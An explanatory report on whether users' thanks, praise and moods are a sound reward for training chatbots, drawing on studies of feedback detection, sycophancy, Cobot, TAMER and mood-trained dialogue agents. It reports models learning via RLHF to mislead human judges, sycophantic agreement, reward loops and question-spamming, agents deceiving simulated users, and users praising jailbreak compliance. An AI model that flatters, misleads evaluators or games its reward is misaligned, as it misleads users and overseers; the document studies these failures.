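Users also thank chatbots after a failed attempt ("thanks anyway") or sarcastically ("great, thanks, now the whole file is gone"), and simple keyword rules misread both. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) treats gratitude in the next message as a sign of satisfaction and words such as "no", "not" and "don't" as frequent signs of dissatisfaction, though it combines this with a language model's rating of each reply. Under the keyword rules alone, the message about the lost file would count as satisfied. "Now write a test, but don't change the function" could count as a complaint, although the user may be happy and moving on to the next task.

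### Four replies and one "thanks"

Suppose the tenant's earlier conversation had gone on longer. The tenant asks how much notice to give, and the chatbot wrongly answers thirty days. The tenant asks for a letter, and the chatbot writes one with the wrong flat number. The tenant corrects the number, and the chatbot fixes the letter. The tenant then asks for a friendlier tone and gets it. The tenant's fifth message is "Perfect, thanks! Now how do I get my deposit back?"

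A developer could give all the credit to the last reply before the thanks, or share it with earlier replies, for instance by halving it with each step back. If the thanks are worth 1 point and there are $k$ replies between a given reply and the thanks, that reply gets $0.5^k$. A third method judges each reply only by the message that comes straight after it. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of programmers' chats with an AI assistant, uses rules of this sort and counts both "thanks!" and a smooth move to the next step as satisfaction.

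| Reply | All credit to the last reply | Credit halves with each step back | Judged by the next message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty days' notice (wrong) | 0 | 0.125 | Satisfied: the tenant moves on to the letter |
| Letter with the wrong flat number | 0 | 0.25 | Dissatisfied: the tenant corrects it |
| Letter with the right flat number | 0 | 0.5 | Unclear: the tenant asks for a new tone |
| Friendlier letter | 1 | 1 | Satisfied: "Perfect, thanks!" |

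None of these methods penalizes the wrong notice period, the most harmful mistake in the conversation, and two of them reward it. Judging each reply by the next message catches the wrong flat number, because the tenant noticed it. But the third reply did exactly what the tenant had asked, and the five-kind scheme could easily count the request for a friendlier tone as negative feedback on it.

The tenant may have written "Perfect, thanks!" only to lead into the question about the deposit, without having any particular reply in mind.

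*Reading Between the Lines* also treats an apology from the agent as a sign that the user had just complained. This is reasonable for analysing old logs, but it would be a bad rule for scoring replies during training, because a policy could improve its score by not apologizing.

### Praise for breaking the rules

Praise becomes useful to a user if it might change what the agent does next. Liu and colleagues found the praise for jailbreaks while studying which requests lead to praise. From each of the two collections, they took 1,000 user messages that had led to praise, 1,000 that had led to negative feedback and 1,000 at random. They used Perspective API to estimate how toxic each of the 6,000 messages was.

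In both collections, the messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. The researchers read some of them and found that users tended to praise the model for answering inappropriate requests that it might have refused. In LMSYS, many of the requests that led to praise were jailbreaks, and users praised the model to encourage it to continue. Rewarding those replies would train the agent to comply with such requests.

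The team also scored how well written and specific the requests were. The requests that led to praise had the lowest average quality of the three groups in LMSYS but the highest in WildChat, perhaps because people there were praising good answers to demanding questions. The paper's opening summary mentions only the lower quality, so it fits LMSYS better than WildChat. Liu and colleagues describe LMSYS as a place where people go mainly to test and compare models, which would attract more jailbreakers than a service that people use for daily tasks.

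These differences are small, and a language model identified which messages were praise, which introduces some errors. The differences are still a reason to look at who is praising an agent and for what. Filtering out harmful requests before counting praise would remove some of the problem.

Liu and colleagues found little sign that users' anger at being refused distorts complaints. Refusals made up less than 3% of replies in every group, and they were about as common before praise as before complaints. They do matter for safety, though. Peng and colleagues found 572 cases in which a user had complained about a justified refusal, and corrected those labels, which were roughly one in 300 of the about 186,000 training examples. When they trained a reward model without the correction, its accuracy at preferring a proper refusal fell from 90.4% to 28.5%.

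### How accurately software finds the cues

Nobody can read a million conversations, so all the large counts depend on a language model to find the cues. The model's precision is the share of the cues it reports that are real, and its recall is the share of all real cues that it finds.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested Mixtral on conversations they had labelled themselves. It flagged 134 cases of feedback, of which 58 matched theirs, so its precision was 43% and its recall was 58%. It put 38 of the 58 in the right category. It never labelled praise as a complaint or the reverse, but it had few chances to, since only nine cases were positive. Some of its false alarms were debatable. One user asked a chatbot how it worked, got a general answer, and then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral labelled this a request for clarification, while the human annotator had read it as a new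 question.

Liu and colleagues got worse results with another model, GPT-4o-mini, when it had to label every message in a conversation. With the earlier team's instructions, it correctly sorted 30% of messages into positive, negative and no feedback. New instructions that included examples raised this to 55%. When the model only had to detect feedback, it missed 64% of cases.

*WildFeedback* (2024) reports a much better figure, with GPT-4 right 91.7% of the time about whether a user showed satisfaction. But GPT-4's precision and recall were both about 73%. These figures imply that only about 15% of the test cases showed satisfaction, so a program that never detected any would have been right about 85% of the time. Even 15% is far more than the 1% of messages that contain outright praise, probably because the paper also counts joking with the agent, following its advice and sharing personal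 details as satisfaction.

Peng and colleagues checked 200 messages by hand and report that the model identified both praise and complaints with high accuracy. If they chose the messages at random, only about two would have been positive, too few to show how well the model recognizes praise.

Despite these errors, a user's next message does help show whether the reply satisfied them. *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (2022) trained a program to judge users' satisfaction. Given the conversation up to the agent's reply, the program was right about 75% of the time, with satisfied and dissatisfied cases weighted equally. Given the user's next message as well, it was right about 95% of the time. But users in these conversations had to explain what was wrong with a bad reply, which ordinary chat doesn't require. The gain was much smaller on conversations from a public chatbot, where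 a combined measure of precision and recall rose from 65 to 71 out of 100. Users of that chatbot didn't have to explain bad replies, and the program hadn't been trained on their conversations.

Human readers don't always agree either. Researchers measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is how often two people give the same label and $p_e$ is how often they would do so by chance. If they agree on 80% of messages and chance alone would give 60%, kappa is 0.5. Don-Yehiya and colleagues reached 0.65 on whether a message contained feedback. Liu and colleagues reached 0.70 on the same question and 0.74 on whether the feedback was positive, negative or absent. These are respectable scores, and they show that people can recognize explicit feedback fairly consistently.

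### Satisfaction with ChatGPT

The largest attempt to infer satisfaction from follow-up messages is OpenAI's study *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). It used automated classifiers to sort a representative sample of conversations without people reading them. One classifier labelled each interaction good, bad or unknown, based on what the user wrote next. According to Solveo's summary, *How People Actually Use ChatGPT?*, good interactions outnumbered bad ones by about three to one in late 2024 and by more than four to one in July 2025.

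Don-Yehiya and colleagues found the reverse, with 15 negative messages for each positive one. ChatGPT in 2025 was a better product than most of the models in the older collection, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The classifier estimated whether users seemed satisfied, even if they didn't say so, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues counted only messages that commented on the reply.

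Solveo also found that the ratio varied by topic, from over 7 for self-expression to 2.7 for technical help and 1.7 for multimedia, such as making images. Users may have got better help with expressing themselves. They may also have noticed fewer failures there, because a conversation about someone's feelings has no test as obvious as whether a program crashes or a picture shows the right number of people.

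The researchers also compared the classifier with button ratings. According to a passage National Review quotes from the paper, "Asking" messages, which seek information or advice, scored higher than other kinds on both the classifier and direct feedback from users. This agreement supports the broad pattern but is weak evidence about single replies, because two measures can agree that one type of request goes better on average and still disagree about many individual conversations. Both measures also record the user's opinion, so they could share the same mistakes, for example if the tenant who typed "Perfect, thanks!" also clicked thumbs-up.

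Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a critique of the paper's methods, reports that the researchers checked their classifiers against human annotators on 149 conversations from WildChat. On the quality of the interaction, the annotators agreed with one another barely more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.13), so there was no consistent human judgment to compare that classifier with.

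A noisy classifier can still show a trend over a million conversations if its errors stay the same from month to month. In training, the danger is that its errors favour one style of reply, such as a cheerful one, and when agreement is this low, developers have no good way to check whether they do.

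## Is a satisfied user a user who has been helped?

A developer who could detect users' satisfaction perfectly would still need to know what the users were satisfied with. "Satisfaction" can mean that the agent did the task, that the user believes it did, that the user enjoyed the exchange, or that the user is better off later. In the tenant's case, some of these are true and others are not.

| Meaning of "satisfied" | What it means for the tenant | When anyone can know |
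|---|---|---|
| The agent did the task | The letter gives the notice period in the lease | When somebody checks the lease |
| The user believes so | The tenant thinks thirty days is right | At once |
| The user enjoyed the exchange | The tenant liked the quick, friendly help | At once |
| The user is better off later | The tenant moves out without owing extra rent | Weeks later |

When the tenant types "thanks", they believe the chatbot has helped and they have enjoyed the conversation, but they are not better off. If the chatbot had asked about the lease and explained that sixty days' notice was due, the tenant would have been better off and perhaps less pleased. An agent can also do a task well and leave the user worse off. For example, it might write exactly the angry message a user asked for, and the user might send it and then regret it.

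The value of thanks as a reward therefore depends on how often users who believe they were helped and enjoyed the conversation also finished their task and ended up better off.

### Approving answers that are hard to check

People can believe that a task is done when it isn't, and training on their approval can make this more common. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave people typically three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers to difficult questions or programming problems were correct, and compared these judgments with the known solutions.

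RLHF made the models better at convincing the judges but no better at the tasks. The judges' false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they approved, rose by 24.1% on the questions and 18.3% on the programming problems. The researchers had not tried to make the models misleading.

Suppose an agent gives 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones, and users approve 45 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones. Training then makes the wrong answers more convincing, so users approve 32 of them. Total approvals rise from 65 to 77, although the agent is still right half the time. The share of approved answers that are correct falls from 69% to 58%. A developer who looked only at approvals would think the agent had improved.

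The judges in this experiment were short of time and didn't need the answers for anything. But a programmer who needs working code can run it and may soon find any mistakes. Models have also become much more accurate since 2024, so there are fewer wrong answers to approve, though the remaining ones may be harder to spot.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Personal advice is harder to check than code because there is often no agreed answer. People also want to hear that they are right about personal matters. Researchers call an agent sycophantic when it agrees with or flatters a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

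Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how common sycophancy is. Across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The team also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

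The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the poster in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either backed them or agreed with the forum that they were wrong. In the third, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with one of two chatbots for eight rounds. Both chatbots were GPT-4o with different instructions, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). One was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other was told to treat them as the opposite.

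The table gives the estimated effect of a flattering reply compared with a critical one, in points on a seven-point scale.

| What participants rated | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How right they had been | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
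| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In every experiment, people preferred the replies that made them less willing to apologize or change their behaviour. Participants who imagined a dispute also wrote a message to the other person. About 75% of those who read a critical reply apologized or admitted fault in their message, compared with 50% of those who read a flattering one.

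One of the experiments also varied the tone of the replies. A warm, informal style made no significant difference to participants' judgments of the dispute or their ratings of the reply's quality. So a developer can't solve this problem just by making an agent less warm and informal.

In another experiment, researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Those who thought it came from an AI rated it lower, but it influenced them just as much. So a poor rating doesn't show that a user has resisted bad advice.

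Participants may not have noticed the flattery. Fortune (2026) reports that they rated the flattering and critical replies about equally objective. Dan Jurafsky, a co-author of the paper, says flattery affects users even when they recognize it.

These experiments give stronger evidence that people prefer flattery than that it harms them. The researchers did not include a neutral chatbot for comparison because they found that people often read neutral replies as approval, so some of the difference in ratings may come from participants' dislike of a chatbot instructed to condemn them. In the live chats, nobody had established that the participants were in the wrong, so some of those who became less willing to apologize may have had nothing to apologize for. The imagined disputes avoid that problem because the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, but the participants had no real relationship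 to lose. The researchers measured intentions right after the advice and didn't check whether anyone later made amends.

### What Claude's users rated highly

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar problems in ordinary use. In 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025, they looked for signs that users were being disempowered. Claude is made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors worked. The paper counts people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

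Someone's values are seldom clear from a transcript, so the team rated conversations for "disempowerment potential", their potential to have one of these effects. Sharma and colleagues compare this to seeing a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and shapes how the patient understands the illness. That creates the potential for disempowerment, but it does no harm if the doctor acts in the patient's interests.

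A small Claude model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest on three scales, each with four levels: none, mild, moderate and severe.

| Type of potential | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The agent supports questionable beliefs or leaves them unchallenged | The agent confirms delusions or makes up information |
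| Distorted value judgments | The user regularly asks the agent to judge right and wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to the agent |
| Distorted actions | The user regularly hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a fairly loose test on a four-level scale, because a mild case rated as moderate would count as a success.

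According to Anthropic's summary of the study, severe cases were rare, occurring in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but under 1% of those about software development.

To find out how users felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues used a separate set of 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up. For all three types, the share was higher in conversations with moderate or severe potential, and this was consistent across topics. Because the overall share was already so high, the difference can't be more than about 20 percentage points.

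The team also looked for signs that the harm had happened. Users who seemed to have acted against their own values, often by sending a message that Claude had written, gave far fewer thumbs-up than the baseline. Some of them wrote things like "it wasn't me". The drop is partly a result of the method, because the team used expressions of regret as one sign of these cases. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs-up than the baseline, because most of them kept those beliefs and had no reason to complain.

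This is evidence that approval can miss serious harm, but it doesn't show that users prefer disempowering replies to better ones. The study was observational, so we don't know how the same users would have rated a different answer. The ratings come only from people who chose to give one, and users who felt uneasy may have left without rating. Each rating also covered the whole conversation, so a user may have liked something other than the part that raised concern.

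Two features of the data may also have widened the gap:

- **Timing.** The share of thumbs-up rose from about 73% in December 2024 to 84% in October 2025, and flagged conversations became more common over the same period. A conversation from late 2025 therefore had a higher chance of both a flag and a thumbs-up. Even if users liked flagged conversations no more than others from the same month, this could put them up to four points above the baseline.
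- **Screening.** The instructions for the screening model list "gratitude disproportionate to service provided" as a warning sign, along with a lack of pushback from the user. People who are very grateful and never object are probably also more likely to click thumbs-up.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 artificial conversations in which the user invited a disempowering answer, generated 32 replies to each, and scored the replies with the reward model. Choosing the highest-scoring replies neither raised nor lowered the share of disempowering ones by much, so this reward model did not favour them as strongly as the thumbs data might suggest.

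### Reasons to trust the user

Outsiders can also be wrong about what helps someone. In one of the artificial conversations, a user who has a report due at five and hasn't eaten asks the agent to "just decide for me". One reply tells the user to eat, rest for ten minutes and then work for 45. Another gives much the same advice but ends by asking what sounds more doable. The grading model classed the direct reply as supporting disempowerment, while the reward model scored it much higher than the other reply, at 0.838 compared with −0.139.

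The direct reply seems harmless. The user is tired and hungry, has asked for a decision and gets a sensible one. A thumbs-up here would be good evidence that the reply helped, and a developer who ignored it to protect the user's independence would make the agent more annoying without making it more useful.

Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone is not a problem in itself, and that the higher ratings could reflect a lasting wish to defer. They also note that losing a skill doesn't necessarily disempower people, as when they stop navigating by the stars because they have GPS. Users may therefore have been right to like some of the flagged conversations.

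Users also want more from chatbots than agreement. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 daily chatbot users and found that their use depended on whether they felt it gave them more agency. Someone who keeps using an agent for this reason knows much better than an annotator what the agent is for. But a perceived gain is still a belief, and it may not last. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomized trials of sustained AI use, neither of which found a clear long-term benefit to psychosocial health or well-being.

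The strongest reason to trust users' satisfaction is that most requests are not about their beliefs, morals or relationships. About 40% of the Claude conversations in the December sample involved software development. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that users sought personal guidance in only about 6% of conversations sampled from March and April 2026.

### Which tasks suit satisfaction as a reward

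Satisfaction is a good measure of help when the user can see the result at once and the result is all the user wanted. Examples include changing the tone of a letter, reformatting a table and fixing an error message. The user may still be too generous or too harsh, but has the evidence to judge.

Thanks are a less reliable sign of help when a reply can look finished and still be wrong. A program may run correctly on the user's first example and fail on the next, and someone who asks for a summary of a long contract usually hasn't read the contract. Medical, legal and tax questions often have this problem too. A single conversation can contain both sorts of task, as the tenant's did. For the notice period, a message sent after the landlord had replied would be much better evidence than the thanks.

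Satisfaction is least reliable as a sign of help when the most helpful answer is one the user doesn't want to hear. This is common when users describe a dispute with their partner, ask for a judgment of their own work, or claim to have a special mission or be the target of a plot. Users may also complain when an agent correctly refuses a harmful request. In Anthropic's sample, an automated classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations seeking personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

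Sycophancy also appeared in 18% of conversations where users pushed back, compared with 9% where they didn't. Some of the users who pushed back were probably correcting a real mistake. But if a user objects to sound advice, the agent gives in and the user thanks it, rewarding the thanks also rewards the agent for giving in.

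## What did earlier agents learn from people's praise and moods?

In LambdaMOO, an online text world, users could train a program called Cobot by giving it simulated hugs and spanks. Users typed messages and simulated actions to one another in a shared set of rooms, and Cobot spent most of its time in the busy Living Room. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues describe what the program learned there between May and October 2000. They also found that satisfied users stopped giving feedback, a problem that could affect any chatbot trained on thanks.

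### Cobot's users went quiet once they were satisfied

Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, bring up sport or politics in one of four ways, comment on the mood of the room, introduce two users, or start one of two kinds of "roll call", a word game in which one person announces a phrase and others join in. Users could then type a command to reward or punish it. Cobot also counted some ordinary gestures, such as a hug or a spank, as weaker rewards and punishments. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2000) note in *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* that users had been making these gestures to Cobot long before they counted as feedback.

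Cobot credited feedback to the last action it had taken unprompted and gave some credit to earlier ones. This caused errors because Cobot also answered users who spoke to it. If someone hugged it for a good answer, the hug was credited to its last unprompted action instead.

Over the five months, Cobot took 63,123 actions, and about 5% of them drew feedback. Of the 254 users who gave feedback, 218 gave it 20 times or fewer, while one, called User M in the paper, gave it 594 times, nearly a fifth of the total. The team had expected uneven feedback, so Cobot learned each user's preferences separately and combined those of whoever was in the room.

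For most users, Cobot learned very little, and its nine actions stayed about equally likely. But it learned that User M liked roll calls, and its policy for User M chose them 99% of the time. User S liked remarks about the room, and the policy for User S chose those 38% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Some preferences depended on the situation. User O, for example, seemed to dislike roll calls mainly when there had already been several.

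Programmers usually judge reinforcement learning by whether the average reward rises, but Cobot's average reward fell. The researchers suggest that users got bored, since people in LambdaMOO valued novelty, and that they saw no need to keep rewarding an agent that already did what they wanted. Users M and S both gave less feedback as the experiment went on, even though Cobot had learned their preferences and followed them whenever the two users were present.

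The gaps in Cobot's data depended partly on how well it was doing, so the data were not missing at random. If chatbot users behave the same way, a fall in thanks after an update could mean that the agent has got worse or that people have come to expect good answers.

The best evidence that Cobot learned anything is that its policy for User M matched the rewards User M had given. That match doesn't show that anyone else wanted more roll calls. The Living Room usually held between five and twenty people, and most of them had expressed no clear preference to offset User M's.

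### An agent that earns more praise by never finishing

Cobot treated people's approval much as a game-playing program treats points, and tried to maximize the expected total over time, counting later rewards for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a point is worth 1 now, 0.9 one step later, and 0.81 two steps later.

W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone built a system called TAMER that ignores later rewards, which is equivalent to using a discount factor of 0. A trainer watches the agent and gives praise or punishment, for instance by pressing one of two keys. People react slightly late, so TAMER spreads each signal over the agent's last few actions. It then fits a model that predicts how much praise each possible action would get in the current situation, and takes the action with the highest predicted praise.

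Other systems that learned from human reward had also used low discount factors. Knox and Stone (2014) report in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* that Cobot's was 0.7, whereas programmers who write the reward themselves rarely go below 0.9. Nobody had pointed out the pattern or explained why it helped.

Knox and Stone's explanation begins with people's tendency to praise more than they punish. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), they reviewed earlier experiments with TAMER and found that 45 of 46 trainers had given more praise than punishment, and the other had given equal amounts. Eight of these trainers were teaching agents that couldn't clear ten lines in a game of Tetris. The paper also cites an experiment by Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal, in which 16 of 18 people gave praise more often than punishment in the first quarter of training, when the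 agent generally performed worst.

Suppose someone is teaching a simulated dog to walk three steps to a door. The trainer gives +1 for each step forward and nothing for a step back, and the lesson ends when the dog goes through the door. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking straight there is worth

$$1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71$$

If the dog steps forward and back forever, it gets praise on every other step, which is worth

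$$1 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.81} \approx 5.26$$

An agent that maximizes the total will therefore never go through the door. Even when it is one step away, going through is worth 1, while turning back and continuing the loop is worth 4.74.

| Discount factor | Walking to the door | Stepping forward and back forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.19 | 1.96 |
| 0.9 | 2.71 | 5.26 |
| 0.99 | 2.97 | 50.25 |
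| 1 | 3 | Unlimited |

The loop becomes the better choice at a discount factor of about 0.755. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem. In the example, the trainer gave +1 only for steps in the right direction, so the problem can arise even when the trainer is careful.

Knox and Stone tested the idea with models of 19 people's praise, based on an experiment in which each person taught a simulated car to rock back and forth until it reached the top of a hill. New agents then learned from those models under different discount factors. With a factor of 1, agents trained on each of the 19 models ended up failing to reach the top within the 400 steps allowed. With 0.99, agents trained on 18 of the models failed. Under all 19 models, agents received more praise per attempt at a discount factor of 1 than at 0, so the agents that collected more praise did worse at the task. Knox and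 Stone watched agents trained on five of the models, and each was going round in a loop.

The people in that experiment had been teaching agents that maximized only immediate praise. They might have changed their approach if they had seen a car looping, so in a second experiment, 42 people trained an agent live in a small maze, each with one of five discount factors. The agents still did worse as the discount factor rose, although each group had only seven to ten people. Some trainers adapted. One, whose agent had a factor of 0.9, reported that the agent barely responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked.

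A trainer who notices the loop can break it by taking away a point for each step back, which leaves the dog's loop worth only 0.53. Praise worth more than 4.74 points at the door would also work, but few people would think to make that praise nearly five times as strong as the rest.

The designer can also change the task so that the dog goes back to the start after reaching the door and continues to collect praise. It then earns a point on every step, for a total of 10, which is more than it earns from the loop. In their 2014 article, Knox and Stone report that this change reduced the problem and sometimes removed it, and that people could then train agents that planned ahead. But the problem returned when agents updated their estimates mostly for situations close to their current one. The researchers tested this restriction with more complex real tasks in mind.

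A chatbot developer who adds up thanks over a whole conversation creates the same incentive. If the tenant thanks the chatbot for every new draft, the chatbot gets more reward for a letter that takes four drafts than for one that is right the first time. Scoring each reply separately, as TAMER does, avoids this. But an agent that considers only the next reaction has no reason to ask an unwelcome question about the lease now to save the tenant money later.

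### Praise often means "yes, like that"

People who create these loops may be using praise to explain the task, without thinking of it as a reward. In *Experiments in socially guided machine learning*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal watched people teach a simulated robot with rewards and punishments. They found that people changed how they taught as they worked out how the robot learned. People also used rewards both to judge what the robot had done and to guide what it did next. A learner that treats this guidance as feedback on its last action will draw the wrong conclusion.

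In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues tested whether people use rewards and punishments to communicate what to do or to reinforce behavior. They asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to reach a house by following a path and keeping out of a garden. Each dog made one move on a three-by-three grid, and the participant responded on a scale that ran from a mild electric shock, through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to a few treats.

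If people expect a dog to collect as many treats as it can, they should avoid feedback that gives it a net reward for going in circles. But 36 of the 39 participants gave feedback that contained at least one loop with a net reward. The researchers had also asked participants which mixtures of rewards and punishments a dog would accept, and by those answers, some of the loops were worthwhile for the dog. One six-step loop through the garden and back to the start earned the dog an average of +1.20, on a scale where a few treats counted as +1 and a shock as −1.

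Participants taught in different ways. One group of 15 praised correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another group of 16 praised any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, so a dog could earn praise by pacing up and down.

These people saw only isolated moves by different dogs, so they could not notice a dog going in circles. In a follow-up, participants taught one dog that improved over several days, whatever feedback it got. After two days of perfect behaviour, the six-step loop still earned +0.67 on average. In a longer version with seven perfect days, it earned only +0.19, statistically indistinguishable from zero. By then, people still praised correct steps, but less than before.

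This tapering is weaker evidence for the communication theory than the first result, because less praise also makes loops less rewarding. But it fits what happened with Cobot. People explain less once the learner seems to understand, so an agent that treats praise as reward will get less reward once it has learned the lesson.

### Chatbots trained on users' moods

Outright praise is rare in conversation, but software can estimate the mood of almost any message. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) used such estimates to train chatbots for casual conversation in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. They rewarded the chatbots for positive sentiment in the user's messages, laughter (the number of times the user typed "ha"), the number of words the user wrote and longer conversations. They also rewarded asking questions, because good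 listeners tend to ask them. The training data came from 14,232 exchanges between people and more than 40 earlier chatbots.

The team then recruited 90 people to talk to the new chatbots and rate them. A chatbot trained without a KL penalty had learned to ask a question at every turn and to make every reply as long as the program allowed. It produced phrases such as "where did you say to me?", and when it told one user "you are so good for you", the user thanked it.

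This chatbot mainly exploited the reward for questions, not the rewards for users' moods. It could earn the question reward on its own, whereas the mood rewards depended on how a person reacted. Chatbots trained with a KL penalty wrote more plausible sentences and got higher scores from raters. These chatbots also became more polite and cheerful, presumably because people in the training data had reacted positively to that.

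Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) ran a second study, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, with about three times as much data and 80 raters. They compared the trained chatbots with the language model the chatbots had started from. Two chatbots trained on a combination of rewards with a KL penalty drew more positive sentiment and laughter than the original model, but people rated the quality of their conversation lower, at 2.23 and 1.98 out of 7, compared with 2.65 for the original.

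The new chatbots repeated themselves more, and their ratings dropped most for diversity. The KL penalty had kept their sentences plausible, but that wasn't enough to make the conversation interesting. The researchers think the chatbots had narrowed their replies to a few kinds of conversation that people had responded well to in the limited training data.

Both studies also trained chatbots on one reward at a time, all with a KL penalty. The table gives the average rating for quality.

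| What the chatbot earned reward for | 2019 study | 2020 study |
|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment from the user | 2.47 | 2.60 |
| Laughter from the user | 1.96 | 2.53 |
| More words from the user | 2.11 | Not tested alone |
| Users' upvotes and downvotes | 2.14 | 2.53 |
| Asking questions | 2.29 | 2.43 |
| Its own cheerfulness | Not tested alone | 1.90 |

Both papers conclude that users' sentiment was a better reward than their votes, which were too rare to learn from. None of these chatbots was good, though, and the evidence that sentiment worked better is thin. The margins of error were about 0.3 to 0.5 points either way, and the gap in the second study was only 0.07.

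In the last row, the chatbot trained to sound cheerful got the lowest quality rating in its study, yet its users reacted more positively than those of any other chatbot trained on a single reward. People tend to respond warmly to warmth. A developer choosing among the single-reward chatbots by users' mood alone would have picked the one that users rated worst.

### Longer conversations or happier ones

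Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) had better chatbots and far more data. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, they used 3.1 million replies that Meta's BlenderBot had given to the public. For each of several cues, they trained a classifier to predict from the conversation so far whether a reply would produce that cue in the user's next message. The chatbot, which they left unchanged, wrote 20 possible replies, and the classifier picked the one with the best prediction.

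Human raters compared the chosen replies with BlenderBot's ordinary ones. The net preference in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which they preferred the chosen reply minus the percentage in which they preferred the ordinary one. A language model judged whether replies were controversial or unfriendly and agreed with the researchers more than 90% of the time.

| Cue the classifier looked for | Net preference | Controversial | Unfriendly |
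|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BlenderBot) | – | 17% | 9% |
| Any further message | −1 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| A message of at least 20 words | +12 | 17% | 12.5% |
| A positive message of at least 5 words | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6% |
| A joyful message of at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6% |

Choosing replies that would keep the user talking made BlenderBot more provocative and no better liked. Pang and colleagues suggest that people may have felt provoked into responding. Choosing replies that would please the user roughly halved the controversial replies. The only positive net preferences in the table that were clearly larger than chance were those for long messages and joyful ones.

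The rule for long messages produced the largest gain in preference but also more unfriendly replies, which is a reason not to judge a cue only by which replies people prefer.

Aiming for joy had drawbacks too. The share of insincere replies didn't fall (22.5%, compared with 20% for ordinary BlenderBot), and Pang and colleagues point out that avoiding controversy could mean avoiding serious subjects such as injustice. The optimization was also mild, since picking the best of 20 replies can raise the KL divergence to at most $\ln 20 - 19/20$, or about 2.05. The study therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if training pushed much harder for joyful messages.

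Under these labels, the tenant's one-word "Thanks!" would also have counted against the reply. Pang and colleagues required at least five words because their software struggled with very short messages and because they took short messages as a sign that the user didn't want to engage. Leaving without a word would have counted against the reply too, under the rule based on whether the user sent any further message.

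### Simulated users who report their feelings

*RLVER* (2025) used simulated moods instead of real ones to train a language model to be more empathetic. The model talked with simulated users, each played by another language model and given its own personality and problem. Each simulated user updated an emotion score during the conversation, and that score supplied the reward. Training raised a model with seven billion parameters (adjustable numbers) from 13.3 to 79.2 on a test of emotional support and left its mathematics and coding ability largely unchanged.

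Simulated users solve some of Cobot's problems because they never get bored or stop giving feedback, and the designer can make them all use the same scale. The paper calls the rewards "verifiable" because a fixed procedure produces them, but that procedure doesn't measure whether any real person feels better. The test also used simulated users with emotion scores, so a high result could partly reflect skill at pleasing that kind of simulation. Testing the trained model with people, some weeks after they had asked for support, would give much stronger evidence.

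A simulated user can also have the same weaknesses as a real one. If the simulated tenant cheers up on hearing "thirty days", the agent learns that thirty days is a good answer. In other experiments, agents trained on approval from simulated users have learned to deceive those users.

### Using praise as evidence

An agent can also learn from satisfaction without trying to maximize it. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes a "self-feeding" chatbot that estimates how satisfied the user is. If the user seems happy, the chatbot saves what the user wrote and learns to imitate it. If the user seems unhappy, it asks what it should have said and learns from the answer. Learning this way improved the chatbot even when it had already trained on more than 131,000 examples of human conversation.

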